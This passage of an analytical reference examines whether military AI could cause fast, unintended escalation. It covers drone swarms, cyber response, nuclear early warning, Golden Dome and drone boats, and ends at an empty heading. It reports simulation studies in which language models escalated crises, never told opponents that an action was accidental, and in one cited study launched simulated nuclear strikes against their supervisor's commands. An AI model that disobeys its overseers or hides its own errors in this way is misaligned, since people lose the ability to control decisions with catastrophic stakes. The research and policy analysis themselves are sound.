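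This limit keeps the damage far below what the formula predicts, and the loss of two swarms of small drones would not amount to a war. But the exchange is over in about half the time people would need to step in, so the limit caps the losses without restoring human control. Officials would then have to decide what to do next, and those on each side might believe that the other side had started it.

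Distance is a better safeguard because it puts time between rounds. A drone flying at 50 meters per second covers 100 meters in two seconds but takes almost 17 minutes to cross 50 kilometers. If software responds only to attacks that arrive, people have plenty of time between rounds when the forces are 50 kilometers apart. They lose that safeguard if software is allowed to respond when it detects a launch, because the next round can then begin while the first drone is still in the air.

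Designers can also write rules that dampen the exchange, such as letting a swarm evade freely but fire only at whatever has fired on it. Horowitz gives them some reason to do so, arguing that leaders want to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation. A rule that commits a country to retaliate before its president has heard of the attack would limit those choices. But a commander who fears losing a swarm in seconds has a motive to choose a more aggressive setting.

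The spiral Altmann and Sauer describe also requires automated weapons on both sides, as they acknowledge. That rules out much current military AI. Maven, for instance, does not respond automatically to Iranian fire.

Ukraine comes closer, because both sides there are automating. But most drones in the war still have a human pilot, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), and even those that can finish an attack alone attack vehicles, buildings and people. For the most part, they do not respond to what the other side's drones do.

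The same distinction helps explain why decades of automated air defense have not produced a flash war. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile gives the other side's software nothing new to respond to, so *g* is close to zero. It would be higher if the system also fired at the launcher. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire, which makes defense harder to distinguish from attack.

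Skeptics can reasonably ask when war at machine speed will arrive. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that it is ten years away and always will be. The paper argues that armed forces have meanwhile come to depend more on information systems and have more trouble coordinating them. People whose job is to reconcile incompatible databases may doubt that a war could be fought without people.

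The absence of a flash war is still weak evidence that one can't happen. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that past crises may have involved strong pressure to escalate but even stronger forces against it. If those forces were mainly people who took hours to think, past crises are a poor guide to an exchange that leaves them out.

### Where the limits are weakest

Both physical limits are weak when armed forces operate close together. A missile flying at 300 meters per second takes just over three seconds to reach a ship one kilometer away, and a laser beam arrives almost instantly. A laser also needs only power and cooling, not shells. Two automated forces that shadow each other in a strait or along a border could therefore exchange fire several times before anyone worked out who fired first. The number of weapons nearby would still limit the damage, unless distant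 forces joined in automatically.

A cyberattack can cross the world in well under a second, and the attacker can copy a program for almost nothing. The main limit is access, because breaking into a well-defended network may take months of preparation, and the same method may not work again once the enemy discovers it. Robert Work gave cyber and electronic warfare as his examples of events that move faster than humans can react.

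The response rule again matters most. Software that only blocks suspicious traffic on its own network gives the other side little to respond to, but software allowed to strike back at the apparent source could start an exchange of attacks, possibly with the wrong country, because attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers.

Purely defensive software can also do harm by mistake. In power grids, water plants and financial clearing systems, false alarms can cause disruption comparable to that of the attacks the software is meant to prevent, according to *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). During a standoff, the damage itself would matter less than what people concluded from it. If a defensive program cut off a city's electricity, officials might at first take the blackout for an enemy attack. A real cyber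 exchange that spilled into military warning or command networks would be more dangerous still, because it could look like preparation for a much larger strike.

### What simulations have found

Scharre doubts that AI systems can handle the ambiguous orders soldiers get, such as permission to defend themselves but not to start a war. His interviewer suggested that language models might do better than older software, because they can take the stakes into account and developers can train them to be cautious. Several researchers have put such models in charge of opposing states in simulated crises.

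The experiment most relevant to the spread of errors is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender up to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorized act. Only the model whose choice was replaced was told.

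Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts encouraged the models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but no model explained that an action had been unintended. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one accident on Claude's side, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote of an opponent with a "consistent escalation bias". GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war after choosing a less extreme action.

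This supports the idea that machines can pass errors to each other, but it provides little evidence about speed. The games were played in turns without a clock, so the models had as much time as they needed to write out their reasoning. Payne notes that human leaders also tend to see accidents as hostile acts, and the experiment had no human players for comparison.

The games also suggest that a model's *g* varies with the situation. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, GPT-5.2's average action was 78 in open-ended games and 200 in games with a deadline. It became much more aggressive when a loss was about to become permanent. A military that tested it only in open-ended crises would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

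In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got calmer results. AI players ran two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis, and in two of the three setups they found ways out, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes followed only in the third, when that side was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals the models are given rather than from the models themselves. But they ran each setup only a few times, and their players could write any move while Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

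If they are right, designers have more control over the danger than Payne's results suggest, since they can choose the goals. But they may not be able to predict what each choice will do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that in an earlier experiment with eight simulated countries, all five language models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. An engineer can't guarantee that *g* stays below 1 if the models can respond differently each time they face the same situation.

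Unlike these games, *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) involves swarms, and its simulation has a running clock. A red swarm flies toward a valuable target while a blue swarm heads for the center of the attackers. The red drones steer around the blue swarm, and both sides take losses. The researchers measured how many attackers survived. Because red is attacking from the start, the simulation can't show whether a false alarm would have made the swarms attack each other.

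The closest thing to a test of speed is a wargame run by RAND, a US research institute. RAND reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems as a way to signal resolve, so the rules for how those systems responded became part of the confrontation. RAND called the work exploratory, and one game can't show how often such escalation would happen.

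A better experiment would be fairly cheap. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying the goals and how players choose moves. To test the flash-war argument, researchers would also have to add false alarms and a clock, then compare games in which people need two seconds to intervene with games in which they need two minutes.

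## Why a crisis makes speed more dangerous

People still decide when to use missiles, bombers and armies, so a clash between two swarms would grow into a war mainly if leaders chose to respond. The second half of the fourth premise is that leaders in an unstable setting respond fast, sometimes to an act that nobody meant as an attack. Leaders have usually shown more restraint than that, but it is hard to tell how much of their restraint depended on having time.

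### Two ways to widen a war without meaning to

Korea in 1950 is a standard example of inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not realize it is crossing the other side's line. That autumn, US-led forces advanced toward the Chinese border. China had issued warnings, but Washington did not believe they marked a real line, and Chinese troops entered the war.

The Cuban Missile Crisis provides an example of accidental escalation. On October 27, 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without authorization from Moscow. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) recounts that this nearly led to US strikes on air defense sites on the island. The officers meant to fire, but the Soviet government, with which Kennedy was bargaining, had not decided to. Horowitz and colleagues count incomplete control over forces, malfunctions, and human error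 as sources of accidental escalation.

Better testing and tighter control can prevent accidents of this kind. They do much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, because a system that works perfectly can still carry out an order that the commander does not realize the adversary will see as escalation.

Deliberate escalation can also follow from an event that neither government chose. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes a third party that hacks a country's nuclear command network while posing as that country's rival. The victim mistakes the intrusion for the start of a first strike and responds. Johnson expects the short decision times of a modern conventional war to make such spirals faster and leave fewer chances to stop them.

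### Losing before there is time to decide

Fast conventional warfare can raise the risk of nuclear war when a country expects to lose quickly. If an opponent can hit 1,000 targets in a day, leaders may fear that they will be defeated, or killed, before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that this fear could push them toward two risky arrangements. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, without waiting for the first explosion. Under pre-delegation, leaders authorize commanders in advance to fire even if they lose contact with the capital.

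The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the second purpose. Accounts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. In most, Perimeter would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. More recently, North Korea has adopted a doctrine that provides for delegating launch authority, according to the Hudson Institute.

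Horowitz claims that this temptation affects some countries more than others. The more confident a country is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to take risks with automation. By this logic, North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation more tempting than the United States does.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a warning has probability *p* of being real. Let *W* be the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and *L* the extra harm, as the leader sees it, of waiting when the attack is real. Launching at once looks better only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means that

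*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

The table sets *W* at 100. The values of *L* are hypothetical.

| Country's position | *L* | Confidence needed to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Most of its weapons would survive | 1 | 99% |
| Many would be lost | 25 | 80% |
| Nearly all would be lost | 100 | 50% |

A warning that is 60 percent likely to be real would lead the most vulnerable country to launch and the other two to wait. Fast conventional strikes can raise *L* for a country whose missiles or command posts are within reach, even if the attacker does not intend to hit them. A shortage of time makes this worse because leaders have to act on whatever value of *p* they have when time runs out.

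Leaders do not make this choice with a formula, and Horowitz offers several reasons to doubt that the danger is as great as it looks. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional wars that go badly, so they would have given some thought to a fast defeat. To destroy an arsenal of mobile missiles, an attacker would have to track the launchers across a whole country, pass their positions to its own forces and strike before the launchers moved. Submarines are even harder to find. But Horowitz also notes that perceptions drive national behavior here. A government that wrongly believes AI has exposed its missiles has the same motive to launch early as one that is right. If nuclear and conventional forces share radars or communications, even a conventional attack could put the nuclear forces at risk.

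*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave the choice to use nuclear weapons to people. These promises don't address how much time people have to decide, so a president with six minutes to approve a launch on warning would satisfy them.

### What time was worth in 1983

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated that American missiles were on their way. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command. He reported a malfunction instead, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

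Oko had shown only five missiles, and Petrov reasoned that the United States would hardly begin a nuclear war with so few. Operators of a separate radar network told him they saw nothing. He was still far from certain. Thirty years later he told the BBC that he knew he had been right only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

So Petrov did not wait for proof. The time was valuable because it let him doubt the warning without ruling out a response. If the missiles were real, ground radars would pick them up before they landed, and his superiors could still act. The warning showed only five missiles, which made a real attack unlikely, and five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so *p* and *L* in the calculation above were both low.

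Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Petrov controlled no missiles. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, even though the radars had not confirmed it, and then order a launch. A policy of firing on the first satellite warning would have removed those later checks.

The case also supports better automation. Software that recognized a launch or dismissed a reflection sooner would give leaders longer to think. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need eight minutes to confirm the launch, aides need five to reach the president, and the country's own forces need seven to carry out an order. That leaves the president ten minutes to decide. Software that halved the confirmation time would raise that to 14.

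How much faster detection helps depends on how far the missile has to travel. If it arrives in 12 minutes, the other steps already take longer than that, so saving four minutes still leaves the president with no time. Neighboring countries would therefore gain least from faster detection, although they need the time most. They might gain more from another use that Horowitz and colleagues describe, automation that helps launch orders get through when communications are damaged. A government that trusts its orders to arrive has less reason to delegate launch authority in advance.

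Faster detection would also do harm if it led a government to remove the watch officers. Horowitz warns that there would then be no officer like Petrov to stop the next false alarm, or that a future officer in his position might defer to the machine.

### Was it ordered?

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in eastern Pakistan, killing nobody. India publicly admitted the mistake two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan did not retaliate. The two countries were at peace, so Pakistani officers had little reason to expect an attack and could wait for an explanation. During a crisis, the same missile would have looked much more like a deliberate attack.

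An autonomous weapon may also act as it was programmed to but not as its commanders wanted. Outside observers can't easily tell this apart from a malfunction or a deliberate attack. The side that owns the weapon may need hours to find out what happened, and even an honest explanation may sound like an excuse.

The RAND wargame on thinking machines, published in 2020, included a misunderstanding of roughly this type. In the game, China faced the United States and its allies in a future conflict in East Asia, and all of them had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, has described the moves.

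At first the machines caused few problems. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from a central AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States set the missile defenses on their warships to full autonomy during an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands, and China watched but did not intervene.

China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans were bewildered and saw no point in the move. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. China may have considered these attacks low-risk because nobody had died. Japan and the United States found the attacks unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

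The game is better evidence for the danger of confusion about intentions than for the danger of machine speed, which RAND blamed for the inadvertent escalation. Speed had little visible role in this sequence. The turning points were an order the Americans could not interpret and a Chinese assumption about what the Americans would tolerate, and both could have led to the same result at a slower pace.

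RAND also found that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. Japan and the United States operated closer to this way. China was closer to the arrangement most likely to escalate, in which machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. But the more cautious allies also lost the initiative, and China ended the game by declaring victory as their fleets withdrew, which a commander could read as a reason to copy China's approach.

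### When no crew is at risk

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg ran seven short wargames with 28 people who had military experience to test whether the crew made the difference. Each team of three to five had 30 minutes to advise a US commander after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance plane. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a similar plane whose four crew members had all died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

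None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. One participant in a drone game said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts, threats of sanctions and a show of force, mainly because they feared that doing nothing would invite another attack.

There were only seven games, but all three teams with dead crew members recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly those three is one in 35. In a survey of 158 US military officers, respondents also favored milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when they learned that the plane's pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

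The participants were American, and none was an elected leader who had to face angry voters. Katunia could not respond to what they proposed, so the games measured only the first retaliation and not any escalation that might follow. Lin-Greenberg also expects the restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones.

Leaders who can easily accept the loss of a drone may send drones where they would not send pilots, and opponents may be quicker to shoot them down. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes the expected result as more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. Whether that is safer depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each is to escalate, and nobody has good estimates of either. For example, ten incidents with crewed aircraft, each with a 10 percent chance of causing serious escalation, would produce one serious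 case on average, while forty drone incidents with a 5 percent chance each would produce two.

The evidence for the fourth premise has a larger gap. These experiments show how people respond when they lose a machine, but the premise is about how they respond when a machine makes a mistake. If an autonomous drone hits a barracks in error, the country deciding how to respond has lost people, and the drone's lack of a crew gives that country no reason to be more forgiving.

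### Four days between India and Pakistan

In May 2025, India and Pakistan became the first nuclear-armed states to attack each other with large numbers of drones. On April 22, gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft in the air battle that followed. India later acknowledged losses, but the two sides still disagree about the number.

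Much of the fighting over the next two days involved drones. India attacked Pakistani air defenses, partly with Israeli-made Harops, which circle over an area before diving on a target. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones toward 36 places in a single night. On May 10, India hit Pakistani air bases with missiles, Pakistan fired back at Indian bases, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

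AI seems to have had a supporting role. India's government said Pakistani drones and missiles were stopped by Akashteer, a network that combines radar data and helps assign air defense weapons. Indian officers later said that AI tools had helped them combine intelligence. These claims come from one side, which had equipment to promote. A Harop can home in on radar signals, an older form of automation, but an operator can also steer it. There is no good public evidence that software on either side started an attack nobody had ordered, or that a machine's error caused any of the major steps.

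The crisis involved new drones in an unstable setting, but it did not test combat at machine speed. India's first strikes came fifteen days after the killings. The main decisions after that came hours or days apart, and the ceasefire followed a call between senior officers on the two sides. The leaders had time, and they used some of it to escalate deliberately before stopping.

The use of drones can support either view. Both countries lost many drones without treating each loss as a reason for a larger war, as Lin-Greenberg's experiments would predict. But missile strikes on air bases followed the drone raids. Leaders may have used drones in place of more dangerous attacks, or the drones may have given them an extra step toward those attacks, and one four-day conflict isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

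### Advice from language models

Leaders short of time may rely on software that can summarize a crisis and suggest options in seconds. Researchers have therefore studied what language models recommend in a crisis.

Later studies followed the design of the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models escalated in simulations of eight countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how one model ran all the countries in each game, which lasted 14 simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and the researchers ran each simulation ten times. The worst model was GPT-4-Base, the only one whose developers had not refined it with human ratings of its answers. Violent and nuclear actions were rare but sometimes sudden and hard to predict.

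Those models are long out of date, but the concern remains with newer ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models. Some of the models launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

Payne's 21 games between models, which also tested their reactions to accidents, more closely resemble a crisis in which a side fears losing before it can decide. Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all of its open-ended games but won 75 percent of those with a deadline. The deadline told the models when a loss would become final but didn't reduce their time to think. The crises with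 deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole effect.

The models could make eight kinds of concession, ranging from minor ones to complete surrender, and never made any. Leaders in a crisis sometimes need a way to back down, and an adviser that never suggests one would serve them poorly.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, released in August 2026, tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the wording and the country in the lead role. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, but they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

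The results differ from Payne's partly because the benchmark's figures are for single answers, while Payne's are for whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn has a 28 percent chance of using one at some point in 16 turns. In Payne's games the models crossed the tactical threshold between 64 and 86 percent of the time, so the number of turns doesn't explain the whole gap. Repeated pressure from an opponent may also draw out behavior that a single question does not.

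The models' answers on the benchmark also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff with one minute instead of ten might ask only once, pass on the answer, and miss the disagreement that asking five times could have revealed.

The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Elbaum and Panter summarize an earlier study of seven models, in which the models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. Some differences may reflect real doctrine. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But results that vary this much between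 studies are a weak basis for predicting what the next model will do.

Neither the benchmark nor Payne's study included human players, so it is also unclear how people would have answered. According to Payne, a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

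Elbaum and Panter think such findings have caused too much alarm, because simple instructions can make models less likely to escalate. They repeated the neutral version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each variant ten times. In the most successful variant, they told the model playing each country to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear attacks disappeared. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers to almost zero cut the score by 48 percent. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent, which suggests that making the model apply an idea was more effective than just providing it.

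The instructions slowed escalation but did not stop it. On the last day, the average score was still 6.5, compared with 11.1 without them. Wording can also make models escalate more. In the benchmark, adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option made three of the eight models more likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Frightened officials might well write such sentences in a real crisis. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so their results don't show whether the more restrained advice would have protected the country.

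## Which deployments raise the risk most

An army may use AI to order spare parts and to judge whether a nuclear attack has begun, but errors in these two jobs have very different consequences. Six questions help distinguish the dangerous uses from the rest.

1. How long is the decision window?
2. How far is the setting from the one engineers tested?
3. Are an opponent's automated systems in contact with this one?
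4. How bad is an error, and can anyone reverse it?
5. Can someone recall the system after it starts to act?
6. Could the opponent mistake the act for a strategic attack, meaning one on its nuclear forces, its leaders or its survival as a state?

The table rates nine uses from 0 (little concern) to 2 (serious concern) on each question. For the decision window, 2 means less than five minutes, 1 means up to an hour and 0 means longer. The ratings are judgments made for this reference, and a difference of one point in the totals means little.

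| Deployment | Decision window | Distance from tested setting | Opponent's machines in contact | Harm from an error | Recall | Mistaken for strategic attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics tools | 0: hours or days | 1: patchy wartime data | 0: none | 0: late supplies, usually fixable | 0: cancel the order | 0: no | 1 |
| Target-list tools in a planned campaign | 0: days or weeks | 1: old data on places that have changed | 0: none | 2: many deaths | 1: mostly before launch | 1: if leaders or nuclear sites are on the list | 5 |
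| Ship self-defense | 2: seconds | 0: incoming missiles at sea, as designed | 0: missiles that do not respond to it | 1: may hit a stray aircraft | 2: no time | 0: happens close to the ship | 5 |
| Air defense over mixed traffic | 2: a minute or so | 2: civilian and friendly aircraft nearby | 0: rarely any that respond | 2: up to a full airliner | 2: no time | 0: unlikely | 8 |
| Drones that choose targets at an active front | 2: may close at launch | 2: streets, decoys, new tactics | 1: both sides are automating | 1: usually a few deaths | 2: none without a radio | 0: the war is already under way | 8 |
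| Armed uncrewed patrols near an opponent in peacetime | 2: seconds at close range | 2: opponent's software is unknown | 2: likely | 2: could sink a crewed ship | 1: while the link holds | 1: in a crisis | 10 |
| Automated cyber response | 2: under a second | 2: opponent's network is poorly known | 2: if it strikes back | 1: often repairable | 1: can stop it but not undo it | 2: may reach warning or command networks | 10 |
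| Missile defense that must fire within minutes of launch | 2: about 30 seconds | 2: no realistic test is possible | 1: opponent's warning systems may react | 2: a wrong shot could start a war | 2: no time | 2: may look like the start of a first strike | 11 |
| Nuclear early warning | 1: minutes | 2: no data on real attacks | 1: each side's warning system watches the other | 2: nuclear war | 1: a warning, but not a missile | 2: this is the error itself | 9 |

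### Golden Dome and the 30-second decision

Golden Dome is the US plan for a nationwide missile shield, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its most ambitious part would place interceptors in orbit and fire them at missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the engines are still burning and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys.

In *Golden Dome* (2026), Frederick Lamb, a physicist who chaired a 2025 American Physical Society study of missile defense, calculates how little time that leaves. A Russian missile aimed at Seattle needs to burn for about 150 seconds. Sensors need about 30 seconds to detect the launch, and computers need another 15 to work out the path. The system then has 30 seconds to determine whether the rocket is an attacking long-range missile, a test or a satellite launcher. That leaves 75 seconds for the interceptor to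 reach it. If a submarine's missile burned for only 100 seconds, the interceptor would have 25 seconds, and Lamb considers an interception in that time practically impossible.

Giving people longer to decide would leave the interceptors less time to fly, so the system would need more of them. Lamb's *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), a conference abstract, puts the minimum at 4,000 interceptors to defend the continental United States against one missile, with 30 seconds to assess it. As a rough rule, the area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of its flight time. If an interceptor has 75 seconds to fly, giving an officer 15 more seconds to decide cuts that to 60 and raises the number of interceptors needed by 56 percent, to about 6,250. Giving the officer 30 more seconds instead would raise it to about 11,000.

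Such estimates vary widely with their assumptions. For a salvo of ten missiles, Lamb estimates 40,000 interceptors and the Congressional Budget Office around 7,800, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. But in any such design, allowing time for human judgment requires more satellites.

Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, said Golden Dome's command and control must be fully autonomous (Sherman, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, 2025). Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The software would recommend intercepts, and the crew would shrink from a dozen people to "two men in a can" (Defense One, *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day*, 2025). With 30 seconds to assess a launch, those two could easily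 be out of the loop in practice.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift toward automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, compare this to a slider. They support Golden Dome and accept that people can't approve each shot in a large attack, but they ask who decides that the threat has grown, which shots the system may then take alone, and what happens if an enemy learns how to move the slider.

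The slider would also move toward automation at the worst time for a mistaken shot. If an interceptor destroyed a satellite launcher in a quiet year, the two governments would have a serious dispute. In a crisis, the other side might think the United States was disabling its missiles before a first strike. But real attacks are also more likely in a crisis, so an alarm is more likely to be correct.

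Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, regards automatic interception in space as low risk. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he imagines having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and says "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you." That argument is good when the missile is clearly approaching the United States, but much weaker in the boost phase, when the rocket is still near its launch site and may be carrying a satellite. No country has ever attacked the United States with an intercontinental missile, so none of the launches a boost-phase system might have fired at so far was such an attack. As in the alarm example, even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms.

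Rivals could shorten the window further. Lamb cites a 1985 US government report that described missiles with burn times of 60 seconds or less. Their engines would stop before the system finished its 75 seconds of detection and assessment. The United States would have to give up boost-phase interception or shorten the assessment even more, which is the kind of pressure the fifth premise describes.

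The rating of 11 is for a weapon that is not yet in service. The first stage of Golden Dome, due by 2028, will mainly link existing systems to stop a surprise attack on US leaders or an attack by a smaller power, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Many of those systems hit missiles later in flight. An intercontinental missile coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes after its engines stop, so operators have far longer to identify it, although decoys then become a problem.

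Twelve contractors passed ground tests of orbital interceptors in 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests of the whole shield concentrated on software and links between sensors and weapons. Guetlein, who leads Golden Dome, has said the Pentagon will not produce boost-phase interceptors if they prove unaffordable, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. Funding is also uncertain, and in November 2026 the program was still running on money from the previous fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

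### Drone boats beside a destroyer

On June 15, 2026, an uncrewed Lightfish, a 12-foot solar-assisted boat, came within several hundred meters of a Chinese guided missile destroyer about 73 miles off the Philippine island of Luzon (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*). The boat carried cameras and no weapons. The destroyer changed course and nobody fired.

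The boat belonged to Seasats, a California company with some US military contracts, and no government had sent it. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Cory Alpert writes that such encounters are part of the company's pitch to investors, and that a warship's crew could mistake the next boat for an armed one under American orders. Beijing warned afterward that close approaches to its navy risked escalation. If anyone had fired, US officials would have had to explain the actions of a boat they did not control.

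The Lightfish was slow and harmless, but both countries have more dangerous boats. On July 12, three American Corsair drone boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran, the first known US use of such attack boats in combat, according to Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026). China has paraded uncrewed boats that it says can identify targets autonomously and attack in swarms, according to Defence Blog's *China displays new unmanned warships*. Warren's *Salaknib 2026* (2026) describes an exercise in which the US Army used uncrewed boats to screen a transport operation in Philippine waters. If armed boats with these abilities met on patrol as closely as in the Lightfish encounter, the automated systems on each side might respond to each other.

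Recalling small attack boats is harder than it may appear. CSBA, a Washington think tank, compares some of them to mobile mines, which travel to an area and wait there until someone orders them to move or explode. Commanders keep control as long as their orders can get through. As with drones, jamming gives designers a reason to let the boats act without a link. Such a boat could also lose its link in peacetime, through a fault or jamming meant for something else.

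A mistake at sea may also put more pressure on commanders than one on land. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) argues that in missile-age naval warfare the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win. A smaller navy that fires a surprise salvo may become the larger one within minutes. If a drone boat sank a frigate by mistake, the admiral who lost it would have to consider whether more missiles were coming and whether to fire first. China and the United States would probably disagree about whose waters the incident happened in, and they have not used military hotlines the way Washington and Moscow did.

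CNAS acknowledges that few major wars have begun with close encounters between ships or aircraft. When a Russian fighter struck a US drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the drone was lost but no fighting followed. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart 2024) describes the Russian pilot's behavior as the kind that would have broken a US-Russian agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Altman and Rogoway likewise expect navies to destroy drone boats more readily than crewed ones, which may produce many incidents in which nobody dies. Patrols still have a high rating because an uncrewed boat could kill a crew.

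### When software hits back

Automated cyber response also scores 10, though there is much less public information about it. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* observes that space and cyber forces opened the campaign against Iran. It also says that software now makes a growing share of the decisions about who can see, communicate and move, in milliseconds and under rules written months earlier. Many of those decisions are about allocating satellites and communication links, which is very different from attacking another country's network. But people would also have to write the rules for a counterattack in advance, without knowing what crisis they would apply to.

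Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) warn in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that AI may make it harder to tell where an attack came from, and that attackers might use cyber tools against an opponent's nuclear command and control. An automatic counterattack could therefore hit the wrong country's network, and the danger would be greatest if that network carried nuclear warning data.

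The score depends mostly on what commanders allow the software to do. If it could only block traffic on its own side's network, the rating for machines in contact would fall from 2 to 0, and the ratings for setting and strategic mistakes would each fall from 2 to 1. The total would drop from 10 to 6, with no change in speed.

### Air defense, and drones at the front

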